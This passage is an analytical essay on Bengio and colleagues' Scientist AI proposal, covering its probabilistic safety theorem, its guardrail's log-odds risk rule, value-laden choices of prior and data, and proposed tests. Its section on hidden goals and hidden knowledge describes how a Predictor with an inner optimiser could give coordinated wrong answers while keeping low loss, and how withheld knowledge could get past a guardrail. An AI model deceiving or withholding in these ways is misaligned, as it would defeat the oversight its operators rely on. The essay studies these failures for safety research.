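If the largest share is one in a million and training can multiply it by at most 100, the chance is at most one in 10,000. If training can multiply it by a million, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. The proof is short. The bound holds at each level of loss, so it also holds for the average over all levels. It is harder to show that the share and the multiplier are small, and Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can compute either of them directly in practice.

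| Part of the safety case | Status |
|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of the two numbers | Proved, if the second number is finite |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued, but not proved for any specific harm |
| Training doesn't greatly increase their share | Argued from the lack of any reward for consequences |
| A perfect Predictor with its guardrail would be safe enough over a whole deployment | Assumed |
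| With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior | Assumed |
| It understands unobserved claims as people intend them | Argued, and open to testing |
| The prior and the records are neutral | Assumed |

Bengio and colleagues illustrate how rare dangerous Predictors would be by imagining a chatbot that gradually causes 100 users severe psychological harm, over 100 important turns of conversation with each. A Predictor acting as the chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns to allow this harm. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

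They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But mistakes often have a common cause. If one Predictor in 1,000 failed to recognise flattery as harmful, about one in 1,000 might misjudge every turn of a chatbot that relied on flattery. Nadaf found a single pattern of internal activity behind many different misaligned answers, which suggests that this can happen in language models. Bengio and colleagues expect training to penalise a systematic misunderstanding because it would conflict with other things the Predictor has learned. But they admit that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the network can vary in harmful ways without much change in its loss.

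*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of an earlier bound by Bengio and collaborators, asks whether anyone can enforce the conditions of such a guarantee without assuming what the guarantee was supposed to establish. The question also applies here, because assuming that training won't greatly favour dangerous Predictors comes close to assuming that training is safe. Still, training doesn't reward Predictors for consequences, which is a real reason to expect the assumption to hold.

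The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, so a hazard that left no trace in the records might not count. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. It also denies any trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the Predictor's training, but the guardrail sometimes withholds accurate answers from users.

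### The value-free ideal again

Bengio and colleagues require the prior and the dataset to function as "purely epistemic inputs". This applies the value-free ideal to a machine. Somebody still has to choose what to measure, decide which records count as facts, and define harm.

Choosing to record temperatures in Zagreb, or to test one drug and not another, is compatible with the ideal. Scientist AI also has a good way to handle biased selection, because it tries to explain why somebody collected a record. The Predictor could learn that companies tend to publish favourable trials, and treat a missing trial as a sign that the results may have been unfavourable.

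That doesn't help much where nobody has measured anything, because the answer depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours explanations with short descriptions. If each extra bit of description halves an explanation's probability, and "men and women clear this drug at different rates" takes ten more bits than "everyone clears it at the same rate", the first explanation starts out 1,024 times less probable. Good measurements in women would soon outweigh this, but until someone made them, the Predictor could repeat regulators' mistake with Ambien. Longino's doubts about simplicity therefore apply to the prior too.

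Deciding which records count as facts raises the problem of inductive risk, as with the disputed slides in Douglas's dioxin case. If developers enter "this slide shows a tumour" as an observed fact, the Predictor has to treat it as certain, whatever later evidence suggests. If they enter "this pathologist reported a tumour", it can compare the report with those of other pathologists and perhaps learn who tends to report too many tumours. Relabelling thus lets the Predictor model a pathologist's possible bias, which is probably the design's best answer to Douglas.

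But developers can't relabel everything, because the Predictor needs some observed facts to learn what a true statement is. Even the Zagreb temperature is an average somebody calculated from many readings at chosen places. At some point, developers have to decide that a source is reliable enough, weighing the risk of treating a falsehood as fact against the risk of leaving a truth in doubt. LawZero also lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, although it isn't a measurement, a computation or a proof, so the strict rule would allow it only as a hypothesis.

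Bengio and colleagues treat the definition of harm and the acceptable level of risk as value judgements for people to make. The Predictor supplies probabilities, as Jeffrey wanted scientists to do, and the guardrail applies the values. But the separation isn't complete. They require training to give some minimum weight to questions about the chosen harm, even though they write that the choice affects only the guardrail and their analysis. With limited computing power, this weighting helps determine where the Predictor is most accurate. The weighting doesn't reward any particular answer, so it seems compatible with Douglas's rule that values must not replace evidence.

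The way the guardrail measures risk is another value judgement. It uses the change in log-odds, where the odds are the probability that the harm happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Consider two answers and a limit of 1:

| Risk if withheld | Risk if released | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.3 | Withhold |
| 10% | 20% | 0.8 | Release |

The second answer adds more than ten times as much risk in percentage points, but the guardrail releases it. A lower limit could block both answers, but any limit that blocks the second also blocks the first. A designer who cares about the expected number of victims might prefer a different measure, and the evidence can't settle which measure is right.

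So if "purely epistemic" means that values had no influence on the inputs, Scientist AI will not be purely epistemic. The safety argument may require only a weaker condition, that nobody chose the prior or the records to bring about some effect through the Predictor's answers. Measuring temperatures in Zagreb instead of Split doesn't violate that condition. Bengio and colleagues think that manipulating the prior or the records in this way would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but their analysis doesn't cover how to prevent it.

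### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

A Predictor might also contain an inner optimiser, a part that searches for outcomes of its own choosing. Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem covers this case because it doesn't depend on where dangerous answers come from. An inner optimiser that always gave the correct probabilities would do no more harm than correct answers do. To cause the kind of harm they consider, it would have to give a coordinated set of wrong answers, and they argue that Predictors that do so are rare.

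But a low average loss wouldn't rule out such a Predictor. Suppose questions about harm make up 1% of the training weight, and one in 1,000 of those matters for a particular plot. Wrong answers to the questions that matter for the plot would affect only 0.001% of the training weight. The argument therefore depends heavily on dangerous Predictors being rare even among those with low loss.

A model may also have learned things that its answers leave out. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to express its hidden variables in ordinary language, and that the Predictor assigns each one a probability. Someone could therefore ask whether the drug is safe, rather than what the company would say, and inspect the reasons behind the answer. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support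 its conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises.

They accept that this is only a partial solution, since a network might have beliefs it can't put into words. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. For a guardrail, withholding could be almost as bad. If the Predictor has detected signs of liver damage but gives a low probability of harm, the scaffold will release the answer. The system is designed to be more cautious when the Predictor is uncertain, but that helps only if the uncertainty shows in its answers.

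### Critics and tests

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the proposal, objects that a system can't learn what causes what from correlations alone and would have to act to find out. This is partly right, but the records can include experiments that people have run. If doctors gave a drug to randomly chosen patients, the Predictor could learn about the drug's effects without treating anyone. It would still depend on people to run the right experiments, so it may learn more slowly than a system that can run its own.

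The post also argues that training on human data brings back the danger of a model playing a malicious character. Relabelling is meant to prevent this, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether it does. Bengio and colleagues propose several tests. Researchers could ask the same question in both forms, such as whether a drug is safe and whether its maker would call it safe, and check that the answers differ when they should. They could also search for dangerous Predictors with similar losses. The search could refute the claim that such Predictors are rare, if it found many, but it couldn't prove the claim.

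A simpler experiment would be to fine-tune an existing language model on relabelled data and compare it with the original. The full design trains the Predictor from scratch so that it doesn't inherit what a language model has learned from imitating people. A poor result from the simpler experiment could therefore be due to the model's earlier training, and a good one might not carry over to the full design.

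LawZero is still developing the system. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that the immediate goal is a guardrail that developers could attach to existing models. Lu and Bengio likewise present Scientist AI as one of several layers of protection, alongside limits on what agents can access, independent checks and human approval. In that role, the Predictor would supervise agents that learned from ordinary human text, so those agents would still have whatever goals they had picked up.
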